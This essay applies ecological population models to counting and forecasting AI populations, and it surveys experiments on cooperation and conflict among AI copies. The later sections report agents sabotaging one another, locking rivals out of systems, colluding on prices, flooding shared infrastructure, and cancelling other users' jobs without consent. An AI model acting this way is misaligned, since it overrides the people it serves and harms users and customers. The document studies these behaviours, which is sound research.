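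Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways to count personas. On the instance-persona view, an individual is one persona in one virtual instance. On the model-persona view, it is one persona of a given model, across all the conversations in which it appears. Suppose a weight set is running in 1,000 conversations that all begin with the assistant persona, and users later push ten of them into the same evil persona. There are then 1,000 virtual instances, 1,010 instance-personas, 2 model-personas and 1 weight set. If the developer later trains a new model to play the same assistant, there is another individual on the model-persona view, but not on a view that treats the character as the same individual across weight sets.

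A census of personas would need clear boundaries between them. Beckmann and Butlin hypothesize that stable characters occupy separate regions in the space of possible personalities, and that a model tends to settle into one of them. If personalities instead vary continuously, the number of personas will depend on how finely researchers divide the space, much as the number of lineages depends on where they divide the family network.

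## How the choice of unit changes the equations and their predictions

Researchers can rewrite a replacement model of an AI population in another unit and get the same forecast, as long as each new unit always contains the same number of old ones. They must also adjust the parameters of the competition equations, much as a shop that switches from selling single eggs to selling dozens must multiply its price by twelve to take in the same money. This conversion is mathematically exact, but AI populations often don't meet its conditions.

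### Converting from one unit to another

Suppose that population 1 is human and population 2 is AI, counted in instances. A researcher wants to count weight sets instead, and each weight set has m instances running. If there are n weight sets, then N₂ = mn. The conversion takes three steps:

1. AI enters the human equation only through the term α₁₂N₂. Writing mn for N₂ turns this into (mα₁₂)n, so the effect of one AI on humans rises to mα₁₂.
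2. In the AI equation, the same substitution gives m dn/dt = r₂mn [1 − (mn + α₂₁N₁) / K₂].
3. Cancelling m on both sides, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by m, gives dn/dt = r₂n [1 − (n + (α₂₁/m)N₁) / (K₂/m)].

The result has the same form as the original equation, but AI's carrying capacity falls to K₂/m and the effect of one human on AI falls to α₂₁/m. The growth rate r₂ stays the same because, when m is fixed, the number of instances doubles exactly when the number of weight sets does.

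The conditions that decide the winner don't change either. Humans can grow from a few members if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁, and the conversion leaves that product the same, since mα₁₂ × K₂/m = α₁₂K₂. AI can grow from a few members if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂, and the conversion divides both sides by m, which doesn't affect whether the inequality holds.

For example, imagine a line of work that could employ 80 million people if there were no AI, or 200 million instances if there were no people. One instance slows the growth of the human workforce half as much as another worker would (α₁₂ = 0.5), and one worker slows the growth of AI as much as two instances would (α₂₁ = 2). The imagined AI population has 50 instances per deployment and 250,000 per weight set, which gives three versions of the same contest:

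| | Counting instances | Counting deployments | Counting weight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances in one unit (m) | 1 | 50 | 250,000 |
| AI's carrying capacity (K₂) | 200 million | 4 million | 800 |
| Effect of one AI on humans (α₁₂) | 0.5 | 25 | 125,000 |
| Effect of one human on AI (α₂₁) | 2 | 0.04 | 0.000008 |
| α₁₂K₂, to compare with K₁ = 80 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
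| α₂₁K₁, to compare with K₂ | 160 million | 3.2 million | 640 |

In every column, α₁₂K₂ is above K₁ and α₂₁K₁ is below K₂. A few AIs can therefore multiply among established workers, but a few workers can't multiply among established AIs, so AI excludes humans.

A competition coefficient can't be interpreted until we know what counts as one AI. Depending on the unit, α₁₂ can show one AI having half the effect of a human or 125,000 times the effect, for the same machines. The product α₁₂α₂₁ is safer to quote because m cancels out of it. Here it is 1 in every column, which means that one worker is equivalent to two instances in both equations. The human capacity of 80 million is therefore equivalent to 160 million instances, and AI wins because its own capacity is 200 million.

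Ecologists had to choose a unit in some of their earliest research on competition. In 1934, the biologist G. F. Gause published experiments on *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. His daily population figures were an index of volume, according to the data page at Stewart Calculus, a textbook's website. Dividing such an index by the volume of one cell gives a head count if the cells stay the same size.

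### When the number of copies per weight set changes

The number of instances in a weight set doesn't stay the same. Popular models gain users, and developers release new models that start with few. The total number of instances N is the number of weight sets n times the average number of copies per set m, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts:

(dN/dt)/N = (dn/dt)/n + (dm/dt)/m

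The growth rate of instances therefore equals the growth rate of weight sets plus the growth rate of copies per set. In its second year, the imagined population still has three model families, but everything else has grown:

| Unit | First year | Second year | Growth factor | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight sets | 12 | 24 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Deployments | 60,000 | 240,000 | 4 | 1.386 |
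| Instances | 3 million | 13.8 million | 4.6 | 1.526 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, which is the constant rate that would produce that much growth in a year. Copies per weight set rose from 250,000 to 575,000, a factor of 2.3 and a rate of 0.833. Adding this to the weight sets' own rate of 0.693 gives the rate for instances, 1.526. Instances per deployment rose only from 50 to 57.5, so deployments and instances grew at similar rates. Depending on the unit, the change in the AI population ranged from no growth to more than quadrupling.

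Chip makers' figures show the same effect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because a larger share of the chips were powerful, so the average chip was about 21 percent more powerful.

Because m changes, a model written in weight sets also needs new coefficients every year. In the first year, 12 weight sets with an α₁₂ of 125,000 reduce human growth as much as 1.5 million extra workers would. In the second year there are 24 weight sets, so the same coefficient gives the equivalent of 3 million workers. But each weight set now has 575,000 instances, and 13.8 million instances at 0.5 each are equivalent to 6.9 million workers.

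Out-of-date coefficients can even reverse the predicted winner. Suppose AI's carrying capacity was originally 50 million instances, or 200 weight sets, and humans would have won. Capacity then grows to 230 million instances, divided among 400 weight sets of 575,000 instances each. In instances, α₁₂K₂ is now 115 million, above the human capacity of 80 million, and α₂₁K₁ is 160 million, below the AI capacity of 230 million, so AI wins. A researcher who counts weight sets but keeps the old coefficients gets α₁₂K₂ = 125,000 × 400 = 50 million, below 80 million, and α₂₁K₁ = 0.000008 × 80 million = 640, above 400, and therefore predicts that humans still win.

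### What growth in capacity measures

The growth factor of 4.6 for instances is Li's measurement of how much the capacity to run agents grew in a year. Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models, because a chip's raw speed can greatly understate how much better it runs them, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the same year. Lo and Zhao count fixed amounts of compute, so in their units the same expansion would presumably be closer to 2.6-fold.

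Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, from May 2026, found that the world's capacity to run models was more than tripling each year. If instances had only tripled, the imagined population would have 9 million of them in its second year instead of 13.8 million.

Capacity limits how many instances can run at once, so the number running grows 4.6-fold along with capacity only if the share of capacity in use stays the same. If that share rose from 30 to 60 percent, instances would grow 9.2-fold, and if it fell from 60 to 30 percent, they would grow 2.3-fold. Use can rise much faster than capacity, at least in some places. Epoch AI reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month, whereas capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year doubles about every five and a half months.

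The same chips can also run very different numbers of instances. *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the chips available in late 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model similar to Kimi K2.6. The result depends on how much text each request includes, so longer conversations could cancel out a year or more of growth in hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that an agent session alternates between using the model, running tools and waiting, and may start several helpers at once. One open session can therefore have several requests in progress at one moment and none at the next.

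The figure 1.526 is also not an estimate of r, the rate of growth without crowding in the competition equations. If instances always fill the available chips, they can multiply only as fast as engineers install more, so their growth rate reflects changes in K. To estimate r, we would need data from a period when chips were plentiful and demand was the only limit. The growth of K isn't steady either. Bogaart and colleagues report that Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

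### Adding different types into one total

A two-population model combines every kind of AI into a single N₂. *Building clone-consistent ecosystem models* (Ansmann and Bollenbach, 2021) sets out a basic test, called clone consistency, for models that can include any number of populations. If the members of two populations are indistinguishable, merging the populations must not change the result.

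A model of lions and antelopes shows how the test can fail. Its equations use the logarithm of each population's size, and in the first run both populations rise and fall in cycles. Ansmann and Bollenbach then divide the lions into two groups with the same properties, and in the second run the numbers settle at fixed levels. The result changes because the model adds the logarithms of the two groups' sizes. The 6 initial lions become two groups of 3, and log 3 plus log 3 gives log 9 instead of log 6.

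The Lotka–Volterra equations pass because they add up the populations themselves, each multiplied by a coefficient, but the coefficients have to be right. Suppose a weight set runs on two companies' servers, and a researcher treats the instances at each company as a separate population. Both populations contain the same AI, so α between them must be 1. If the researcher uses 0.5 and each population has a K of 100, the populations settle at about 67 each, or 133 in total. The total should still be 100, because splitting the instances into two populations doesn't make room for more of them.

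When the types really do differ, combining them into one total is exact only if they have the same r and K, slow each other's growth as much as their own, affect humans equally and respond equally to humans. Suppose there are four types of AI, each with a K of 100. If a member of one type slows another type half as much as it slows its own (α = 0.5), each type stops growing when

N + 3 × 0.5 × N = 100

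so N is 40 and the total is 160. If α is 1, growth stops as soon as the four numbers add up to 100. A researcher who measures K for one type and uses it for all AI would therefore be right in the second case and 60 short in the first. The difference could decide the competition with humans. If humans have a K₁ of 130 and each AI burdens them as much as one more human would, a few humans can grow among 100 AIs but not among 160.

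The predicted total also depends on how researchers divide AIs into types. With α at 0.5, the total reaches 100 with one type, 160 with four and about 185 with twelve, and it approaches 200 as types are added. A forecaster who counts every lightly modified fine-tune as a separate type, and leaves α at 0.5, will predict almost twice as many AIs as one who counts them all as a single type. Ansmann and Bollenbach similarly note that if a model fails their test by producing errors for identical populations, it will also produce errors for very similar ones.

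Using the correct total of 160 as the combined K solves only part of the problem, because the combined equation contains only the total population, not its division among the four types. If each type has 25 members, the equation correctly predicts growth of 37.5 times r per unit of time. It predicts the same growth if one type has 100 members and the others have hardly any, but the total then barely changes at first, because the large type has reached its limit and the others are growing from almost nothing.

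Unequal growth rates cause a different error. Suppose two uncrowded types start with 100 members each, and one doubles every year while the other grows sixfold. The total grows fourfold in the first year, fivefold in the second and 5.6-fold in the third, even though neither type's growth rate changes. Someone who took r from the first year would forecast 12,800 members after three years, but there would be 22,400.

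Instances counted as one type need to match only in the properties that a calculation uses. To estimate electricity demand, a researcher can add up all the instances that draw the same power, whether they write code or answer questions about tax. That total would be a poor basis for predicting which of them will replace programmers.

### Chance and shared failures

The competition equations allow a population of 2.4 individuals. The fraction makes no difference when counting 3 million instances, but the number of model families has to be whole. *Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka–Volterra populations* (2024) models competing microbes using whole numbers and random events. The rate of competition within a species is proportional to the number of pairs, x(x − 1)/2, so a lone microbe has no competition from its own species. Smooth equations in effect use x²/2, which gives 4.5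 pairs among three individuals instead of 3. For 3 million individuals, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a million.

Small populations can also die out by bad luck. Suppose that each unit produces a new one at an average rate of 1 a year and disappears at a rate of 0.8 a year. A smooth equation predicts growth at a rate of 0.2 a year from any starting number. If births and losses are random, however, a unit may disappear before it has produced anything. Let q be the probability that a unit and all its descendants eventually die out. The next event is a loss with probability 0.8/1.8 and a birth with probability 1/1.8. After a birth there are two units, and the descendants of both must die out:

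q = 0.8/1.8 + (1/1.8) × q²

The solution below 1 is q = 0.8, the loss rate divided by the birth rate. If the units are the three model families, the population therefore dies out with probability 0.8³, or about 51 percent. With the same rates but the 3 million instances as units, extinction is practically impossible, because its probability is 0.8 to the power of 3 million, which has more than 290,000 zeros after the decimal point.

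The calculation assumes that units fail independently, but copies of one weight set don't. A serious flaw in the weights is present in every copy, and a developer who discovers it may withdraw them all on the same day. Lo and Zhao also mention failures of shared infrastructure, interruptions to the supply of hardware or energy, and coordinated shutdowns.

Suppose that each of 3 million instances has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given cycle. If they fail independently, about 150,000 will fail, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than a thousand. If they all run on one weight set and fail together, all 3 million stop in 5 percent of cycles and none stop in the rest. The average loss is still 150,000 per cycle, but the chance of losing everything at least once in 20 cycles is 64 percent. If the instances are divided among twelve weight sets that fail independently, the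 chance of losing all of them in one cycle is less than one in a thousand trillion. The most useful unit for estimating the risk of extinction is therefore whatever fails as a whole, which might be a weight set or a data centre that runs several.

Shared failures also reduce long-run growth. Lo and Zhao treat each lineage as so large that the luck of individual instances averages out, but failures of the whole lineage remain random. Long-run growth then depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor. Suppose a lineage triples in a normal cycle and shrinks to 1 percent of its size in a failure, and failures occur in 5 percent of cycles. The ordinary average growth factor is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 2.85, and a large lineage whose instances failed independently would grow at nearly that rate. If they fail together, the long-run factor is 3^0.95 × 0.01^0.05, or about 2.26 per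 cycle.

Anyone who still has a weight file can start new instances after all the existing ones are lost. A model in which a population can never recover from zero would therefore exaggerate the danger to a lineage whose weights are stored.

### Mixing units

A researcher who takes parameters from several studies can easily combine figures that count different things. For example, a forecaster might know that instances are growing at a rate of 1.526 a year and believe that the market has room for ten model families. Starting from three families, a growth equation with r = 1.526 and K = 10 predicts between six and seven families after one year and nine after two. But if instances grew only because people opened more conversations with existing models, there would still be three families in both years.

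Mixing units causes worse errors when it involves the competition coefficients. In the worked example with 80 million workers, multiplying the α₁₂ for weight sets (125,000) by the K₂ for instances (200 million) gives 25 trillion, which makes AI look overwhelming. Multiplying the α₁₂ for instances (0.5) by the K₂ for weight sets (800) gives only 400, far below the human capacity. If the α₂₁ for instances is used with that same K₂, α₂₁K₁ is 160 million, far above 800. Humans then seem certain to win.

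Writing the units beside each number catches these errors. Here α₁₂ is in workers per AI and K₂ is in AIs, so their product is in workers, and a researcher can compare it with K₁. The comparison is valid only if "AI" means the same thing in α₁₂ and K₂.

Estimates of K also depend on whether a forecaster measures hardware capacity per chip or per megawatt. The technology site Wccftech gives NVIDIA's results for running DeepSeek V4 Pro on two generations of chips. A GB300 runs 57.5 agents at once and an H200 runs 1.4, a ratio of about 41. Per megawatt, the figures are 61,400 and 2,600, a ratio of about 24. If a data centre with a fixed power supply replaces its H200s with GB300s, its capacity will grow about 24-fold, and a forecaster who uses the ratio per chip will overestimate the new K by roughly 70 percent.

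The unit of time also affects the predictions. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between about three months and a year. When humans restore failed instances but offer no other reward, the favoured share of helpful behaviour can't exceed p/c, where p is the chance of a shared failure in a cycle and c is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up to help. Lo and Zhao note in a footnote that this limit depends on how one defines a generation. Suppose a shared failure occurs in 5 percent of years and helping takes 10 percent of an instance's resources in every cycle. With yearly cycles, the limit is 50 percent. With three-month cycles, the chance of a failure in each cycle is only about 1.3 percent, so the limit falls to about 13 percent. Using the yearly figure of 5 percent with three-month cycles would make the limit almost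 four times too high.

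## Whether an AI population competes with itself

In the competition equations, a growing population slows its own growth, whether its members are running out of food or killing each other. That may be enough to forecast population size. But someone who wants to know whether AIs would restrain each other needs to distinguish three things that can all be called internal competition. Crowding means members use up a resource other members need. Conflict means they act against each other, for example by fighting or sabotage. Selection means inherited variants spread at different rates.

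| Unit | Crowding | Conflict | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances of one weight set | They share chips, memory and power | Possible if their tasks or users clash | None in the weights, which are identical |
| Deployments | They share customers, budgets and computing time | Possible if their owners are rivals | Possible if people copy the instructions and memories of successful agents |
| Weight sets | Only those that are running use many resources | Only through their instances | Developers keep and fine-tune some and drop others |
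| Lineages | Different lineages share chips, and so do the copies within each one | Only through their instances | Some lineages spread faster than others, as do some weight sets within a lineage |

Identical instances can crowd each other without any conflict or selection. Suppose some chips produce 6,000 tokens per second and run 100 instances of one weight set, at 60 tokens per second each. If another 200 instances start, all 300 get only 20 each. If users give up on instances slower than that, the population stops growing at 300. No instance has done anything to another, and because they all have the same weights, which ones stop doesn't affect the mix of weights.

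A researcher who counts lineages would record a population of one throughout. A population of one has, by definition, no internal competition, even though the lineage's copies now run at a third of their former speed.

Conflict and selection can occur separately. If two instances of one weight set sabotage each other, the same weights survive whichever instance wins. Two fine-tunes on different companies' servers may never interact, yet one can spread because more customers choose it.

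### Argentine ants

The Argentine ant shows how much a population can gain when its members don't fight. It has spread from South America to warm coasts around the world, where workers often move freely among nests many kilometres apart. Biologists call a large network of nests without hostile borders a supercolony.

Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, collected ants at 33 sites along 6,000 kilometres of European coast, from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. They put pairs of workers from different sites in a vial for ten minutes. The sites belonged to two supercolonies. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart their nests were, but 235 of the 241 trials between workers from different supercolonies ended in death.

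This hostility seems to be inherited. After 18 months in the same laboratory conditions, when all the original workers had died, the new generation still killed members of the other supercolony. But hostility didn't depend on overall genetic similarity. Nests within the larger supercolony differed considerably in their DNA, and genetically distant nests were no more aggressive to each other than similar ones. Giraud and colleagues suggest that the ants respond to particular inherited recognition cues, so two ants that differ in many genes can live in peace if these cues match.

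Seethaler (2006), in *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*, reports an estimate that border clashes around one small Californian supercolony killed at least 15 million workers in six months. Moffett writes in *Behavioral Ecology* that the largest supercolony in the state might contain a trillion ants. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* notes that this supercolony is probably part of the same one as the dominant populations of Europe and Japan. All of these ants would add only one to a count of supercolonies.

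In *Loss of Intraspecific Aggression in the Success of a Widespread Invasive Social Insect*, Holway, Suarez and Case (1998) measured how fighting affects colonies. They set up 44 laboratory colonies, each with 3 queens and 500 workers, and connected them in pairs to a shared feeding area. Some pairs came from nests that fought each other and the rest from nests that didn't. In the fighting pairs, more workers died, fewer went out to forage and food came in more slowly. By the end, the peaceful pairs had more than three times as many eggs, larvae and pupae as the fighting pairs, and about twice as many workers. The analysis included only 15 peaceful pairs and 6 fighting ones, but the differences were statistically significant.

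The peaceful colonies still competed because they had to share their food. In two thirds of the peaceful pairs, queens from both colonies moved into one nest, merging the two colonies into one. A count of colonies would have shown a decline just as these pairs came to have more workers than the other pairs. Holway and colleagues conclude that once colonies fuse, the density of workers is the most meaningful measure of population size.

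Less conflict inside one population can harm another. In the competition equations, K doubles when the same food supports twice as many workers. Suppose a native species has a K of 800 workers, and each Argentine worker slows its growth as much as 0.6 native workers would. If fighting among themselves keeps the Argentine ants at 1,000, their total effect equals that of 600 native workers, and a few natives can still multiply among them. If peace lets the Argentine ants reach 2,000, the effect rises to 1,200 and the natives can't recover.

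Experiments with a real competitor support the same conclusion. In *Colony-structure variation and interspecific competitive ability in the invasive Argentine ant*, Holway and Suarez (2004) reared colonies of *Forelius mccooki*, an ant that Argentine ants meet in the wild, next to pairs of Argentine ant colonies. The *Forelius* colonies laid fewer eggs, foraged less and had fewer living workers if the Argentine pair was peaceful than if the pair fought. In the field, the researchers added Argentine ant colonies where the two species were competing for bait. The Argentine ants abandoned the bait if the newcomers fought with the local Argentine ants, but kept it if they didn't.

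*Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) reports that the ants form supercolonies in Argentina too, though these were only 25 to 500 metres across. Biologists had thought for some years that the ants became peaceful only after leaving South America. Within the Argentine supercolonies, ants in the same nest were no more closely related than ants from different nests.

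This difference in size affects selection. A mutation might, for example, make more of its carriers' larvae grow into queens, which lay eggs but don't forage. It could spread within a supercolony even while leaving the supercolony short of workers. Pedersen and colleagues argue that in Argentina, a supercolony weakened in this way can lose out to its neighbours, which removes the mutation. A supercolony that covers a whole coast has few neighbours that could displace it. Peace among its members therefore doesn't stop selection among them, and may remove a check on selfish variants.

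### Crowded stems and rival mutations

Plants can crowd each other to death without anything resembling a fight. In a dense stand of plants of the same age, the larger ones shade the smaller ones, which die and leave room for the survivors to grow. Ecologists call this self-thinning, and often describe it with the formula

w = cN^(−3/2)

where w is the average mass of a plant, N is the number of plants per square metre and c is a constant. If N falls to a quarter of its original value, the average plant becomes eight times as heavy, so the total mass of the stand doubles. Some ecologists argue that −4/3 fits better than −3/2, but either exponent means that the stand gets heavier as the number of plants falls.

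Stems of one genet can also thin each other, as the shoots did in Harper and White's ryegrass plots. After a fire, aspen roots may send up tens of thousands of shoots per hectare. Most of these shoots die within a decade or two, and a forester who counted genets would miss their deaths.

Many clonal herbs avoid much of this loss. Their ramets pass water, sugar and minerals to each other through runners or underground stems, so a shaded ramet can live partly on what a sunlit one produces. A crowded plant also tends to put up fewer new shoots, and its shoots often don't become dense enough to kill each other. Once the connecting runner rots, the sharing stops and the ramets on either side compete for light much as unrelated plants do, although their genes are as similar as before.

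Selection can work without conflict, as it does among microbes in a process biologists call clonal interference. Bacteria copy themselves by dividing, so useful mutations that arise in different cells normally stay in separate lines of descent, and the lines compete. Suppose one cell in a population of a billion acquires a mutation, A, that lets its line grow 5 percent faster per generation than the rest. A hundred generations later, when the line has about 130 cells, a cell elsewhere acquires a different mutation, B, with a 10 percent advantage. The B line catches up after about 105 more generations, when each line has roughly 22,000 cells, and goes on to take over, so A disappears even though it was an improvement.

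Much the same could happen to AI models. If one developer fine-tunes a model to write better code and another fine-tunes it to draft better contracts, customers who want a single model may give up one of the improvements. But developers can sometimes merge the two weight sets and keep much of both improvements, which is closer to sexual reproduction in animals and plants. Clonal interference should therefore be weaker among models that developers can merge easily than among bacteria.

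### The argument that copies won't compete

A population made up of copies of one AI might seem unlikely to have any internal conflict. The argument goes like this:

1. All instances of a weight set have the same weights.
2. The weights determine an AI's goals, so the instances have the same goals.
3. Agents with the same goals have no reason to act against each other.
4. Copies of an AI will therefore not compete with each other.

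The starting point is true by definition, but it applies only to a single weight set. An AI population usually contains many weight sets, and even two fine-tunes of the same base model may have learned different goals.

It is much less clear that identical weights produce identical goals. Arbel and colleagues list other influences on what an AI pursues, including its operator's instructions, its users' requests and its accumulated memories. These can differ between two instances of one weight set. For example, two airlines could use the same model to set fares, and the instances would compete because each airline would tell its agent to fill its own planes.

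Training can also build different goals into a single weight set. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes a game in which one model plays three characters, red, blue and green. The developers reward each character's moves according to that character's score. The model learns to pursue the score of whichever character it is playing, even though all three share the same weights.

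Copies with identically worded goals can conflict if those goals refer to the agent itself. If two copies each want "this contract to go to me", only one can get it, so a count by goals can treat them as separate agents. Copies that want the same outcome may still clash if they have different information. For example, two instances repairing the same program could keep undoing each other's work, each believing it was correcting a mistake.

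Finally, copies could compete even without conflict. Copies that agree about everything still need chips to run on. In one of Shulman's superorganisms of emulated people, a copy might agree to stop so that another could use its hardware, but the hardware would still be scarce.

### One player or four

Researchers often use game theory to predict whether AIs will cooperate, and some safety proposals rely on setting AIs against each other. Kulveit points out in *The Pando Problem* that the results depend heavily on how one identifies the players. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence, with a point for every hit. He found it hard to produce a real fight because the part of the mind controlling each hand knows too much about the other.

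A public goods game shows how much the number of players matters. Four instances each receive 10 points per round and choose how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If an instance contributes C points and all four together contribute T, it ends the round with

10 − C + 1.6T/4

An instance gives up each point it contributes and gets back 0.4. If the four instances are separate players who each care only about their own score, they should all contribute nothing, and each ends the round with 10. If they are a single player, each point contributed returns 1.6 to that player, who should therefore contribute everything, leaving every instance with 16.

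Kulveit adds an intermediate possibility. An AI that expects similar AIs to choose as it does can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. It would then compare 16 with 10 and contribute, even without communicating. But the comparison with toothpicks overstates how closely instances are connected. One brain controls both hands and receives information from both, whereas two instances have separate contexts and learn about each other only through messages or the results of each other's actions.

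Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had language models play this game. In one of their three studies, four real copies of a model, all given the same instructions, played 20 rounds together. The researchers told some groups that they were playing against themselves and others only that they were playing against other AI agents. They ran 50 games for each combination of model, instructions and description of the opponents.

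Telling models that they were playing with copies of themselves often increased cooperation, but not always. It raised contributions by up to 2.5 points per round for Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to prioritise mutual benefit, and for Qwen3 with selfish instructions. It lowered contributions for Llama 4 with selfish instructions and didn't significantly change GPT-4o's behaviour. Llama 4 with neutral instructions is the clearest evidence that copies don't automatically cooperate. Its four copies were contributing almost nothing by the end of the game, whether or not they had been told that they were copies.

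In the other two studies, each model played a different model, but in half the games the researchers falsely told it that it was playing itself. The effect depended heavily on the wording. In the first version, when told it was playing itself, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.3 points less if both players had cooperative instructions and 3.0 points more if both had selfish ones. After the researchers reworded the rules and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, these changes shrank to 0.5 less and 0.1 more. Some of the original effect may have come from the repeated reminders, which Sonnet 4 occasionally treated as suspicious. These models are more than a year old, so the direction of the results may not hold for current ones.

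Similarity can make copies fail together as well as cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents, which could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed each other at the same moment. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all found the same solution, which was to write programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. The resulting crowding was so extreme that in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

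In another experiment, agents cooperated even though their instructions made them rivals. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with orders to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Collusion is profitable for any group of sellers, so their shared weights may not explain the result. Testing this would require comparing them with a group of agents running on several different models.

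### Copies with different jobs

Anthropic tested more directly whether identical weights prevent conflict. It told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The instances initially had no information about one another. Researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, shutting down each other's programs and sometimes locking each other out of the system. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs still ended in a truce. In several runs, the instances held a speed contest between their versions, and the losers then gave up their assignments. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

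The instances in each group had the same weights, so the fights began because of their conflicting instructions. The weights did affect how the fights ended, since different models given the same conflicting instructions behaved very differently. But the fights did not select among weight sets, because the winner of each fight had the same weights as the losers.

Users' requests will usually conflict because people want more of something than is available, not because they give their agents flatly incompatible orders. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In each, it compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in a team apparently all ran on the same model as the coordinator, so the comparison holds the weights constant and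 changes which agent receives which requests.

Teams whose members could send each other messages did worse in every setting. The table gives three of the four as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for researchers | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Testing time before a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
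| A clinic's calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a joint meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. When agents could not communicate, teams did much worse in the computing budget setting, falling to 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, teams that could not communicate often did as well as those that could, or better, probably because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

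Much of the gap came from poor coordination rather than conflicting goals. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the meal and trip tasks, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but often hadn't seen it before ordering.

Some agents did conflict, though. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against those of humans. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the jobs the agents cancelled or cut back were less important. So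 conflict among AIs doesn't always waste resources as it did among the ants, although it may still harm the users whose jobs are cancelled.

Changes in organisation closed much of the gap without changing the weights. For the computing budget, the researchers added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's work by value. Teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator, which did not have those instructions, reached 84.3 percent.

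Training may improve cooperation further. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will increasingly train agents as groups instead of relying on clever prompts. If that happens, measurements of conflict among today's agents will be a poor guide to later populations. Better cooperation would not remove crowding, however. In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens but a budget of only 100 million, so even perfectly cooperative agents would have had to leave almost two thirds of that demand unmet.

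## Measures that do not depend on one unit

A researcher can sometimes avoid counting AIs altogether. A shortage of computing power, for example, is the same whether one agent handles all the jobs or each job has its own agent. Other measures still count something, but the result depends less on how AIs are divided into individuals.

### Measuring resources instead of individuals

Ecologists often record both the area that corals or plants cover and the weight of their living tissue (biomass). Neither measure changes much when a colony or clone breaks in two. Cover is also useful for studying competition for space, because ground that one species occupies is not available to another.

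But a stable total can hide a lot of change. In *Population dynamics and life histories of foliaceeous corals*, Hughes and Jackson used yearly photographs to follow five species on Jamaican reefs from 1977 to 1980. Total cover, the number of colonies and the mix of sizes stayed stable. Yet of the 883 original colonies, 315 died and 499 lost part of their tissue at least once. Partial death also split colonies, which added 189 to the count. *Coral reef assessments based on cover alone mask active dynamics* makes the same case with data on 4,385 Caribbean colonies.

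Population models often use a Leslie matrix, a table that gives each age group's chance of surviving the year and its average number of young. Hughes (1984), in *Population dynamics based on individual size rather than age*, still counts colonies but replaces ages with sizes and allows colonies to shrink or break up. Age is a poor guide to a coral's prospects because partial death, splitting and fusion break the link between age and size, as Hughes and Jackson explain in *Do corals lie about their age*. Hughes and Connell (1987), in *Population dynamics based on size or age?*, found both young and old colonies in virtually every size class. In Hughes's 1984 simulations, based on one calm year and one stormy year, corals of the same age ended up with hugely different sizes, death rates and numbers of offspring.

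The same method could work for weight sets, with the number of running instances as their size. Suppose that S weight sets have few users and L have many, and that next year's numbers are

S′ = 0.5S + 0.3L + 100

L′ = 0.1S + 0.6L

Each year, half of the little-used weight sets stay little used, a tenth become popular and the rest fall out of use. Of the popular ones, three in ten become little used, one in ten falls out of use and the rest stay popular. Developers release 100 new weight sets a year, all with few users at first. The numbers settle at about 235 little-used weight sets and 59 popular ones. If developers release 200 a year, both numbers double.

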